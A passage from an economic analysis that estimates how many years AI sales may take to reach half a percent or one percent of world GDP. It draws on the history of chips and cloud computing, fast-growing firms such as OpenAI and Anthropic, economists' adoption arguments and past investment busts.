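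The answer can therefore be 14 years or 76, depending on the starting point. Invention is the least useful starting point, because the time between an invention and a product people will buy is a poor predictor of how fast sales grow afterwards. It is also hard to choose one invention. The chip industry could be dated from the integrated circuit of 1958 instead of the transistor, and AI has at least as many possible beginnings.

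A share of GDP is a better starting point because it puts industries from different periods on the same scale. But the date an industry reaches a given share is uncertain when growth is slow. Chip sales rose from 0.08 to 0.10 percent of world GDP over the 1970s, so a small error in the sales figures could move the date they reached 0.1 percent by several years.

AI sales in late 2026 are between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of world GDP, so the last two rows are the relevant ones. Chips took 14 to 21 years to grow from that share to their first year above half a percent, which fits the view that AI will take a decade or two. But AI reached this share much faster. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from 0.01 to 0.1 percent in about a year and a half, between spring 2025 and October 2026, which took chips roughly twenty years.

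### Do later industries grow faster?

Some evidence suggests that new technologies now affect the economy sooner than they used to. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) describes the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam power contributed to productivity only after 1830, decades after the Industrial Revolution began, because the sectors that used it were at first a small part of the economy. The gains from computers and communications technology came faster and were larger than steam's early gains. Kishtainy expects AI to affect productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, meaning those, like steam, that most of the economy uses, but without the spectacular growth that some enthusiasts predict.

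However, a technology can raise productivity quickly without its suppliers' sales growing as fast. Computing raised productivity unusually quickly, yet chipmakers' share of world GDP hardly changed between 1995 and 2019. When competition forces prices down, most of the gain goes to the firms that use a technology, and the industry that supplies it may stay small. A faster effect on productivity is therefore weak evidence that AI sales will reach half a percent of world GDP sooner.

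Cloud computing is a more direct comparison. Amazon launched its cloud business, AWS, in 2006. By autumn 2025, AWS had sales of about $132 billion a year, or 0.11 percent of world GDP. The whole chip industry reached that share around 1980, nearly thirty years after several firms had begun making transistors. AWS, only one of several large cloud firms, took nineteen years. In 2026, AWS's sales rate rose to $184 billion a year. At that rate, the cloud industry would make up half a percent of world GDP if AWS's rivals together sold about two and a half times as much as AWS. Cloud computing would then have reached that share in no more than twenty years, though AI spending would have contributed near the end.

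An industry can probably also grow faster if it can take over existing spending. Smartphones could replace ordinary mobile phones and cameras, and online advertising could draw on budgets that had gone to newspapers and television. Railways and electricity suppliers had to build expensive networks before they could serve most of their customers. Without comparable sales histories for all four industries, we can't tell whether this difference had the expected effect on how long each took to reach 0.5 percent of world GDP.

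The chip industry provides limited support for the idea that sales can grow quickly when buyers redirect money they already have. In the 1970s, chip sales depended on other firms designing new products that used chips, and the industry's share of GDP rose slowly. In 2026, a few very large companies redirected cash from their older businesses into data centres, and chip sales more than doubled in a year. AI developers may benefit in the same way if businesses pay for AI out of their existing software and staff budgets, but they also depend on data centres that have to be built first.

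### Applying the growth of chips to AI

The chip industry's past growth rates can also be applied to AI's current share of world GDP. The table starts from the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.10 percent of world GDP, and applies the rate at which chipmakers' share grew in each period.

| Period | Yearly growth of chips' share of world GDP | Years for AI to reach 0.5% | Years for AI to reach 1% |
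|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1964 | 29% | 6 | 9 |
| 1964–1979 | 4% | 40 | 58 |
| 1979–2000 | 9% | 18 | 26 |
| 2000–2024 | Slightly below zero | Never | Never |
| 2024–2026 | 58% | 3.5 | 5 |

(The first row uses GDP growth from 1960 to 1964, since the world series does not go back further.)

If size matters most, the best comparison is the 1979 to 2000 row, when the chip industry had the share of world GDP that AI has now, and AI needs 18 years. If age matters most, AI is closer to the chip industry of 1957 to 1964 and needs six years. Young industries can grow fast because few potential customers have bought their product yet, while larger industries need more money, workers and equipment for each further percentage point of growth. AI is as young as the early chip industry but as large as the later one, so it is hard to say which period it should resemble.

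The last row shows the fastest growth but is poor evidence that AI will take only a few years. AI caused most of the growth from 2024 to 2026, so using it as a precedent for AI would be circular. Memory is an even more extreme case. WSTS forecasts that its sales will rise from 0.19 percent of world GDP in 2025 to 0.80 percent in 2026. Sales can rise this fast because memory was already a large industry with established customers, and its suppliers could raise prices without first building factories. A new industry whose prices are falling has to grow through new use.

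The boom shows that buyers can increase their spending on a technology very quickly when they want it badly enough, but not whether AI users will do the same.

### The industries missing from the comparison

Chips appear in comparisons like this one because they became a large industry. If a hundred new industries reached 0.01 percent of world GDP and ten of them went on to reach half a percent, typically after twenty years, then a new industry at 0.01 percent would have a one-in-ten chance of reaching half a percent. A table of the ten successes would show the twenty years but leave out the ninety industries that never got there. AI has already passed 0.1 percent, so it should be compared with industries that got at least that far, whose chances were presumably better. Estimating those chances would require a list that includes the industries that stalled.

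Adding more successful industries would not solve this problem, and it could bias the sample toward industries that grew quickly. Suppose ten industries all passed 0.01 percent of world GDP in 1990, and five needed 15 years to reach 0.5 percent while the other five needed 50. A table made in 2026 would include only the five fast ones, because the others would not reach 0.5 percent until 2040. Its median would be 15 years, although half of the ten industries take 50. This bias is worst for recent technologies, so it can make later industries appear to grow faster than earlier ones even if they don't.

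The boundaries of an industry are also easier to draw after it has succeeded. A researcher could choose memory chips in 2026 to get a fast case, or all chips since 1948 to get a slow one. Whether the chip industry counts as a success also depends on the date. In 2019, seventy-one years after the transistor, its sales were 0.47 percent of world GDP, so a table of industries that had reached half a percent and stayed there would have left it out.

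## How fast can small firms grow into very large ones?

A sector of small firms grows when its leading firms sell more, when new firms enter, and when big established companies start selling the same kind of product. These can happen at once, so a sector can grow faster than the typical firm in it. Suppose five firms each sell $2 billion a year, and their sales grow 1.5-fold annually. After three years they sell $34 billion together. If by then new firms sell $10 billion and an established software company sells $15 billion to its existing customers, the sector has grown from $10 billion to $59 billion, or 1.8-fold a year. This assumes the newcomers attract new spending, since sales they take from the first five firms add nothing to the total.

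The AI industry has already grown in this way, with a smaller firm growing faster than a larger one. OpenAI's booked revenue will be about 2.7 times as large in 2026 as in 2025, while the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic will be about five times as large. The combined figure rises faster because Anthropic, which sold only about a third as much as OpenAI in 2025, will sell nearly twelve times as much in 2026.

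Established companies can also increase AI sales quickly, though their accounts may not show it. Google already has data centres, sales staff and contracts with businesses, so it can sell AI without having to acquire these first. If its customers switch from another Google product to an AI one, AI sales rise while Google's total revenue stays the same.

The growth of the leading firms still matters, because half a percent of world GDP is more than the combined revenue of six firms that each bring in $100 billion a year. Very few firms have reached that size quickly.

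### Firms that grew tenfold

OpenAI's revenue first exceeded $1 billion in 2023 and reached $13 billion in 2025. That autumn the company projected $100 billion for 2028, according to The Information, a technology news site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (Greg Burnham, October 2025) compares this projection with the past growth of other companies.

Burnham found four US companies in the past fifty years whose revenue grew from less than $1 billion to more than $10 billion in three years. They were Google (2002–2005), Uber (2014–2017), the gas exporter Cheniere Energy (2015–2018) and the vaccine maker Moderna, whose sales jumped in 2021 because of the pandemic. Only Moderna clearly grew faster than OpenAI. Anthropic has since grown faster than OpenAI, with revenue of $386 million in 2024 and more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

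The next tenfold step took much longer. Seven US companies went from about $10 billion to $100 billion within ten years, and their median growth was 1.3-fold a year. Outside the United States, the only comparable case he found was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

| Company | Years from about $10 billion to $100 billion | Average yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (in 2024 dollars) | 5 | 1.6 |
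| Tesla, Meta | 7 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 | 1.3 |
| Walmart | 9 | 1.3 |
| Google | 10 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's 2025 projection (from $13 billion) | 3 | 2.0 |

Growth in some years was much faster than the averages. Almost all of Nvidia's growth came in two years near the end of the period, when its revenue more than doubled twice, starting from about $28 billion. Burnham looked for other companies that had more than doubled their revenue in one year from above $10 billion, and found two. Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere went from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022 when gas prices spiked. Revenue at both companies levelled off and then fell over the following two years.

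These lists have gaps. Burnham had no comprehensive database of company revenue, so he relied largely on queries to three AI models (GPT-5 Pro, Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) and checked some of the answers by hand. He left out growth that came mainly from mergers, and he concentrated on recent US companies to limit differences in market access, politics and the supply of capital. Any cases he missed would make fast growth look rarer than it is. The list of firms that reached $100 billion is probably more reliable, because such firms are few and well known.

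Six of the seven US companies reached $100 billion in revenue in the last fifteen years, which Burnham thinks may be a trend in OpenAI's favour. Part of the explanation is that the milestone has become easier to reach, since $100 billion fell from 0.3 percent of world GDP in 2000 to less than 0.1 percent in 2026. The trend is therefore less encouraging than it looks for how quickly the AI industry could reach a given share of GDP.

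### Why growth usually slows with size

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's growth rate does not depend on its size, a rule economists call Gibrat's law. Under this rule, each firm's sales are multiplied every year by a random factor drawn from the same distribution for large and small firms. This helps explain why a few firms become enormous, because many years of high factors compound. It also implies that a firm with $10 billion of sales is as likely to double next year as one with $10 million.

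Real firms depart from this rule in two ways. Small, young firms that survive grow faster on average than large, old ones, and the growth rates of large firms vary less. The physicist Eugene Stanley and his co-authors measured the second effect in 1996, using data on publicly traded US manufacturers. The spread of growth rates was roughly inversely proportional to the sixth root of a firm's sales, so it was about a third narrower among firms ten times as large. If a large firm behaved like ten independent small ones, the spread would be about two-thirds narrower, because most of their ups and downs would cancel. The difference suggests that the parts of a firm tend to rise and fall together.

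A somewhat narrower spread of growth rates makes extreme growth much rarer. Stanley and his co-authors found that the distribution of firms' logarithmic growth rates falls off exponentially on both sides of its peak. Suppose the peak is at zero growth and the standard deviation is 0.2 for firms with $1 billion of sales. About one firm in 270 then at least doubles its sales in a given year. At $10 billion of sales, the standard deviation is 0.136 and only about one firm in 2,700 does.

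Those odds are for a firm picked at random. Fast-growing software companies are a closer match for a firm that has just tripled its sales. In data from the investment firm ICONIQ, the growth rate of such companies drops by a third to a half each time revenue doubles beyond $50 million. Revenue doubles eight times between $50 million and $13 billion. By this rule, a company growing 1,000 percent a year at $50 million would be growing between 4 and 39 percent a year at $13 billion. OpenAI was growing at about 200 percent a year when it reached that size. Extending the rule over eight doublings is uncertain because it comes from much smaller companies, but the gap is so large that OpenAI clearly did not slow down as much as software companies normally do.

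Anthropic's accounts give a more direct reason to expect slower growth. In September, its existing customers were spending about nine times what they had spent before (a net revenue retention of about 900 percent), according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its revenue over twelve months had grown about 13-fold. If both figures cover the same period, existing customers accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. To keep up that pace, a customer whose spending rose from $100,000 to $900,000 in one year would have to spend $8.1 million the next year and $73 million the year after.

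Anthropic can also find new customers, but it has already reached many of the largest. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the past year. The number of such customers in that group therefore cannot double. Beyond that, Anthropic's growth has to come from smaller or foreign companies, from consumers, or from customers who spend more.

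Firms often slow down because they cannot recruit and train people fast enough, but this constraint has been weak so far. Anthropic's revenue grew by 1,200 percent while its headcount grew by only about 170 percent, so revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million.

### Is OpenAI on course for $100 billion in 2028?

Burnham concluded from these precedents that OpenAI would "probably not" reach its target. He thought the strongest counterargument was that OpenAI's revenue was still tripling each year, so it could reach the target even if growth slowed somewhat. OpenAI's projection already assumed a slowdown, with revenue growing 2.3-fold in 2026, 2-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028.

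OpenAI has beaten the first of those figures. It booked $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第二季度营收67亿美元 增速18%远不及对手Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. If the run rate stays at $50 billion in December, the fourth quarter will bring in about $12.5 billion and the year's total will be about $35 billion, compared with the $30 billion the projection implied. Adding up the quarters is better evidence than drawing a straight line between run rates, which gives a little under $40 billion.

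Revenue of $35 billion would be 2.7 times the 2025 figure. None of the companies Burnham found had grown that fast in a single year from revenue above $10 billion. Gilead came closest, with revenue reaching 2.3 times the previous year's.

OpenAI's revenue now needs to grow 1.7-fold a year for two years. Its run rate can grow slightly slower because, at $50 billion, it is already well above the year's booked revenue. The table below starts from the run rate at the end of November 2026 and applies a constant growth factor.

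| Yearly growth of the run rate | Run rate at the end of 2028 | Revenue booked in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 1.3-fold | $86 billion | $76 billion |
| 1.55-fold | $125 billion | $101 billion |
| 2-fold | $212 billion | $153 billion |

OpenAI's run rate has to grow about 1.55-fold a year for the company to book $100 billion in revenue in 2028. At 1.4-fold, the run rate would reach $100 billion by the end of that year, but booked revenue would fall short. At 1.3-fold, the median for the seven US companies, OpenAI would book about a quarter less than $100 billion. ByteDance averaged slightly more than the required rate over five years, and Nvidia grew faster than that from a size similar to OpenAI's.

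OpenAI's run rate has been flat at $50 billion since September. If it stays there for another six months, it will then have to grow almost 1.9-fold a year. But two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting stop, because OpenAI's growth has been uneven all year. In the second quarter, the run rate grew at a pace that would almost double it in a year, and in the third, at a pace that would multiply it by five.

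OpenAI's chance of reaching $100 billion in revenue in 2028 now looks roughly even, up from October 2025. Burnham suggested then that even $50 billion in 2028 would be impressive. OpenAI will take in $50 billion in 2027 if its run rate stays at its current level.

OpenAI's newer forecast, from September, is more ambitious. It has revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030 and totaling $840 billion over the five years, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. At a steady growth rate, revenue would rise 1.8-fold a year and reach about $112 billion in 2028, but the five-year total would be only $760 billion, so OpenAI must expect faster growth in the earlier years. The forecast implies almost tenfold growth in four years, from a base nearly three times its 2025 revenue.

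### Where the revenue could come from

To grow, a firm also needs enough customers with enough money. Burnham noted that OpenAI expected only $50 billion of its 2028 revenue to come directly from ChatGPT, its chatbot. That equals 210 million subscriptions at the price of the "Plus" plan, and OpenAI had 20 million paid subscriptions of all kinds in April 2025. He thought OpenAI would probably also compete for the advertising and shopping revenue that now goes to Google, Amazon and Meta. It has started to do so, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* puts ChatGPT's advertising revenue at $3 billion a year.

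For work, Burnham made a rough estimate of what AI firms could earn in the near term. He assumed that tasks people can do remotely account for 20 percent of a world GDP of $110 trillion, that AI makes this work 10 percent more productive, and that OpenAI captures 10 percent of the gain:

$110 trillion × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = $220 billion

He called these numbers speculative and expected competitors to take some of the revenue. The same calculation for the whole industry would put AI sales for work at 0.2 percent of world GDP. To reach half a percent from this source alone, AI would have to make remote work 25 percent more productive, or its sellers would have to capture a quarter of the gain. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue already equals 60 percent of his $220 billion, although some of it comes from consumers.

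### What an exceptional year implies about the next one

A firm that grows far faster than its reference class shows that the usual rate is not an upper limit. Whether it keeps growing depends on why it grew so fast. Burnham found four companies that grew from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years, and only Google went on to reach $100 billion. Moderna and Gilead each met a large medical need with a new product, and Cheniere benefited from the gas market, while Google kept finding more users and advertisers.

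Four cases with one success are too few to give reliable odds, but they are more useful here than the list of seven, which leaves out the firms that stalled.

Some slowdown is also likely because people pick out a firm after an unusually good year. Part of that year's growth probably came from conditions that won't recur, such as a popular new model or a rival's mistake. Future revenue depends heavily on how much of the firm's lead survives. Suppose a typical large firm grows 1.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's lead over that rate, measured in logarithms, halves every year. Starting from threefold growth in 2025, OpenAI's revenue would grow by factors of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.4 over the next three years, reaching about $60 billion in 2028. If the lead shrinks by only 30 percent a year, the factors are 2.3, 2.0 and 1.7, and revenue reaches about $103 billion.

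The second set of factors is almost identical to OpenAI's own projection. So OpenAI and a sceptic who relies on past cases may disagree only about whether an exceptional growth rate fades by 30 or 50 percent a year. On this measure, OpenAI's lead shrank by only about 13 percent in 2026. That supports OpenAI's view, but most of the year's growth came before the run rate stopped rising.

Anthropic may set a record before OpenAI does. If its run rate grows 40% a year from October's $81 billion, its revenue will be about $100 billion in 2027, up from less than $5 billion in 2025. None of the companies in Burnham's study grew nearly that fast.

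Customers' demand for AI drives the growth of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two model developers spend much of their money on computing that runs on Nvidia's chips. If demand for AI weakened, all three would probably slow together, so they are not independent examples of how fast firms can grow. Their records are good evidence that firms can grow very fast during an AI boom, but not of how long the boom will last.

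Even if the two leading developers grow very fast, with OpenAI's revenue reaching $100 billion in 2028 and Anthropic meeting its own target for that year, other firms would still need about $400 billion from outside customers for AI sales to reach half a percent of world GDP. New firms would have to grow even faster than OpenAI did to bring in most of that by 2028, so established companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon would have to supply most of it.

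## Why might it take AI a decade or two?

AI can reach half a percent of world GDP only if customers find uses for it worth several hundred billion dollars more a year. People who expect this to take a decade or two mostly accept that AI models will keep improving, but they doubt that companies, hospitals and governments can change how they work fast enough to get much out of them. Most of their arguments, though, are about how soon AI will speed up economic growth, and AI sales can rise long before that happens.

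### Firms have to reorganise first

In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that "it will take decades for AI to have big econ impact". "GPT" here stands for general-purpose technology, not OpenAI's models. Steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to have wide effects, Hanson writes, because firms had to reorganise their processes and build up the other equipment and skills that make a new technology useful. Some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* similarly say that businesses need time to integrate new tools.

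The usual example of slow adoption is the electric motor, whose history the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations began selling electricity to the public in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories. They took about two more decades to reach half, and factory productivity surged only in the 1920s.

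A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts throughout the building. When owners switched to electricity, many at first just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Owners whose old buildings still had years of use left had little reason to hurry.

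Hanson quotes a reply from Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business at MIT. McAfee expects generative AI to have its effects sooner than steam or electricity did, because people can get it over the internet and use it in ordinary language. Hanson answers that making money with AI takes much more than access and ease of use, and that many firms have found it hard. McAfee's argument is strongest about how soon firms will start using AI, but it can take longer for AI to change what they produce, which is where Hanson's argument is strongest.

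Hanson reserves "big impact" for effects that show up in GDP growth or in the share of people who work, though he grants that millions of people already pay about $10 a month for language models. An AI industry with sales of 0.5 percent of world GDP might not show up in either measure. In David's history, too, factory owners spent years buying motors and electricity before productivity surged. But those sales grew slowly because most owners put off converting, so the need to reorganise can also hold back a supplier's revenue.

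Hanson wrongly bet that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. The forecasting site Metaculus resolved its question about the bet, *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020), against him.

Robin Hanson gave another reason to expect gradual change in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that most innovation is "lots of little things", and that big ideas need many small ones to make them work. As an example, he said that the speed and efficiency of each year's best locomotive had risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the largest jumps making up only a small part of the total improvement. He therefore thought AI was unlikely to arrive without much warning, and put human-level AI at least a century away.

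Steady progress can still be fast. Improvements of 1 percent a week compound to 68 percent in a year. OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined run rate of $131 billion without human-level AI.

### Much of the economy is slow to change

Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, explains in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) that less productive sectors tend to take up a growing share of the economy, an effect economists call the cost disease. A large part of GDP is therefore already in inefficient sectors that governments run or subsidise. "They just won't adopt AI, or use it effectively, all that quickly," he writes.

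Sectors that do adopt AI run into bottlenecks. Even if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs still depends on how fast regulators approve them. Cowen also expects people to become the weakest part of teams of people and AI, so a smarter model will add little to what the team produces. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. But he expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which by his account took up to forty years.

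Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has put numbers on the bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports one of his illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. A standard formula shows how the gain can be so small. Let s be the share of inputs that AI makes free, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another:

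GDP gain = (1 − s)^(−σ / (1 − σ)) − 1

The formula gives 19 percent if s is 0.5 and σ is 0.2. With the same σ, free software would raise US GDP by about 0.5 percent, since software makes up about 2 percent of the economy.

AI sales could reach half a percent of world GDP without the sectors that are slow to adopt it. Suppose 70 percent of the world economy never buys any AI. The other 30 percent would have to spend 1.7 percent of its output on AI for sales to reach 0.5 percent of world GDP, or 3.3 percent for sales to reach 1 percent. That is a lot for a new product, but close to what Americans already spend on software.

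We can turn forecasts of AI's effect on growth into forecasts of its sales by assuming that AI sellers collect a certain share of the extra output. The table shows how large that share would have to be under three forecasts, assuming each applies to the whole world. The second is by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, as reported in Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). The third is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that firms can profitably use AI for only about 5 percent of tasks within ten years, according to Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI*.

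| Forecast | Extra output | Share of it that sellers need for sales of 0.5% of GDP | For 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen | About 5% after ten years | 10% | 21% |
| Jones and Tonetti | 4% by 2040 | 13% | 26% |
| Acemoglu | 1.1% after ten years | 46% | 92% |

If sellers collect a tenth of the extra output, as Burnham assumed for OpenAI, then Cowen's forecast implies AI sales of about 0.5 percent of GDP after ten years and 1 percent after twenty, which matches the slower view almost exactly. But AI sales are already 0.1 to 0.2 percent of world GDP. If sellers collected only a tenth of the gains, AI would already have raised world output by 1 to 2 percent, and few firms report gains nearly that large.

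AI sales can rise by more than economic output does, because customers may shift spending to AI from other suppliers, and companies still experimenting with AI may pay for it and gain nothing. So a modest effect on growth doesn't cap AI sales, at least while customers are willing to pay.

The cost disease could also reduce AI's share of GDP more directly. If AI keeps getting cheaper and people cannot use much more of it, spending on AI falls. With an elasticity of 0.25, for example, a tenfold drop in price would raise use only 1.8-fold, and spending would fall by more than 80 percent. So far spending has risen instead, because people keep finding new tasks for AI. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), co-author Michael Chui of the consultancy McKinsey observes that the cost per token (the chunks of text that models process) has fallen, but the number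 of tokens has risen even faster. AI's share of spending depends on new uses continuing to outpace falling prices, which new uses of chips failed to do between 1995 and 2019.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

The best adoption figures come from the US Census Bureau. Every two weeks it surveys 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each one answers every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services in the past two weeks. Since then it has asked about any business function, which raised the figures, so the two series are not comparable. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the adoption rate under the old question grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025.

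Under the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the surveys. The Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question because of an executive order, and the share was 25.0 percent at the start of November. At this pace, the number of firms using AI grows about 1.5-fold a year, much faster than electric motors spread but much slower than AI revenue is growing.

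OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew 4.5-fold in the first ten months of 2026, while the share of US businesses using AI grew 1.4-fold. The comparison is rough because the two developers also sell to consumers and foreign firms. But if the number of those other customers grew at a similar rate, spending per customer roughly tripled.

This decomposition supports the slower view's best argument about sales, which is that new adopters alone probably won't bring in enough. Large firms adopted AI first. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census study, found that the 18 percent of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 accounted for 32 percent of employment. If spending follows employment, sales would only have tripled if every remaining firm had adopted AI that winter and used it as intensively. The possible gain is smaller now, since more firms have adopted. Sales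 need to grow 4.6-fold, from $131 billion to $600 billion, so existing users would have to keep spending more, and that probably depends on the kind of reorganisation that David described.

Firms that already use AI could use it much more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of firms with AI use it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms use AI, a much higher rate than the Census Bureau's, but the executives themselves use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

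Small businesses can use AI a lot without adding much to AI companies' sales. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small-business training programme in August 2026, and 86 percent used AI, up from 56 percent in 2024. Only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Of those who use AI, 63 percent do so daily, but 73 percent rely on free tools or spend less than $100 a month, as The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports. Even at $1,200 a year from each customer, AI sellers would need more than 500 million such customers to reach half a percent of world GDP, so the revenue has to come mainly from heavy users.

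### More use without more profit

Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people at companies and other organisations in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI, and the share that was extending it across the organisation rose from 38 to 44 percent in a year. But the share that attributed any operating profit to AI stayed at about 37 percent, and the share that attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and described its effect as significant stayed at 6 percent.

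The 37 percent figure is a coarse measure. A company whose profit gain from AI rose from 1 percent to 3 percent counts the same in both years, and respondents may not know how much of their employer's profit comes from AI. Still, if AI were quickly raising profits at many more companies, the figure should have risen.

Nearly three-quarters of the high performers had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits David's account, although there were only 92 high performers and the survey cannot show whether the redesign or the profit came first. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had. Firms are better at predicting their own use of AI. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of US firms planned to be using it within six months, and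 the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that actual adoption matched this by the end of June.

Customers' lack of profit from AI has not yet held back its sales. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose about ninefold between August 2025 and May 2026, while the share of organisations reporting that AI had affected their profits barely changed. A fifth of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI, but 60 percent expected their organisation to invest more over the next year. Almost a third had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI. That moves money from software companies to AI companies whether or not the buyer profits more.

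The most detailed evidence on how gains get lost comes from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines public data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of which AI tools they used. It matches each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer programmers used AI.

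| Output after adopting all three generations of AI tools | Multiple of the level without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

People still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release, and these steps have become the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.2 that reproduces Jones's figure. In four large app marketplaces, they found that the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. They cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

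Developers who buy AI by the token pay for all the code it writes, including code that nobody releases. AI revenue can therefore grow with the amount of code written, even if the amount of software released grows much more slowly. This seems unlikely to last for many years, because a company that pays for many times as much code but releases only 30 percent more software will eventually ask what it is getting for its money. If many companies ask at once, AI sales could fall.

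### What a bust would do

*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* compares extending the AI revenue trend indefinitely to assuming that an accelerating car will one day pass the speed of light. Judging how long a trend will continue requires knowing what causes it and whether that cause will last. AI revenue is growing partly because of heavy investment, and earlier investment booms ended badly.

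*Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026), a section of the World Bank's *World Development Report*, expects AI capital spending by the largest US data-centre owners to be about 2 percent of US GDP in 2026. It says this is about the same share as railway investment in the 1860s and more than double telecoms investment at its peak. The telecoms comparison depends on which spending is counted, because the section also gives a figure of $121 billion for US telecoms companies in 2000, which was about 1.2 percent of US GDP and more than half the AI share. The telecoms companies spent 0.36 percent of world GDP that year, compared with nearly 0.6 percent for the four largest AI spenders today.

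The asset manager Vanguard instead compares how much each boom raised investment as a share of GDP. The increase peaked at about 1.3 percentage points near the fifth year for railways and post-war car manufacturing, and at about 1.2 points slightly later for telecoms. AI investment has risen by about 1.1 points in under four years. It has grown faster than most of the earlier booms and is already close to their peaks.

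Telecom companies had built so far ahead of demand that only 2.7 percent of fibre-optic lines were in use in 2002. The industry had about $1 trillion of debt, and 23 companies went bankrupt. The World Bank describes the AI boom as mainly funded by debt too, but that is doubtful for the four largest spenders, which could still cover their investment from their own cash in 2026, though only just.

Revenue recovered from these busts at very different speeds:

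- **Railways.** US railways' gross earnings fell by about a tenth after the financial panic of 1873 and regained their old level around 1879, going by the yearly totals in *Poor's Manual of the Railroads*.
- **Telecoms.** Phone companies lost relatively little, because households kept paying their bills. Their suppliers lost much more. Cisco, which makes internet equipment, needed four years to get back to its 2001 sales, and its rivals Lucent and Nortel never did.
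- **Chips.** Sales fell by about a third in 2001 and passed their 2000 level in 2004. As a share of world GDP, they did not do so until 2025.

Nvidia resembles Cisco because it sells equipment to companies that are building ahead of demand. OpenAI and Anthropic are more like the phone companies because their customers pay every month, though those customers can leave more easily. A bust would therefore hit the investment measure first, then the value-added measure, and the sales measure least. Sales could still fall if investors stopped covering OpenAI's losses, forcing it to raise prices or limit use, or if start-ups that buy AI with investors' money ran out of cash.

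Suppose AI sales fall by 20 percent a year for two years, from $131 billion at the end of October 2026 to $84 billion. Over the same two years, 0.5 percent of world GDP rises from $640 billion to $700 billion. If sales then grow 1.3-fold a year, the median for the large firms in Burnham's list, they pass $131 billion again in mid-2030 but don't reach 0.5 percent of world GDP until 2038.

| Path of AI sales from October 2026 | Years to 0.5% of world GDP | Years to 1% |
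|---|---|---|
| Double every year | 2.4 | 3.5 |
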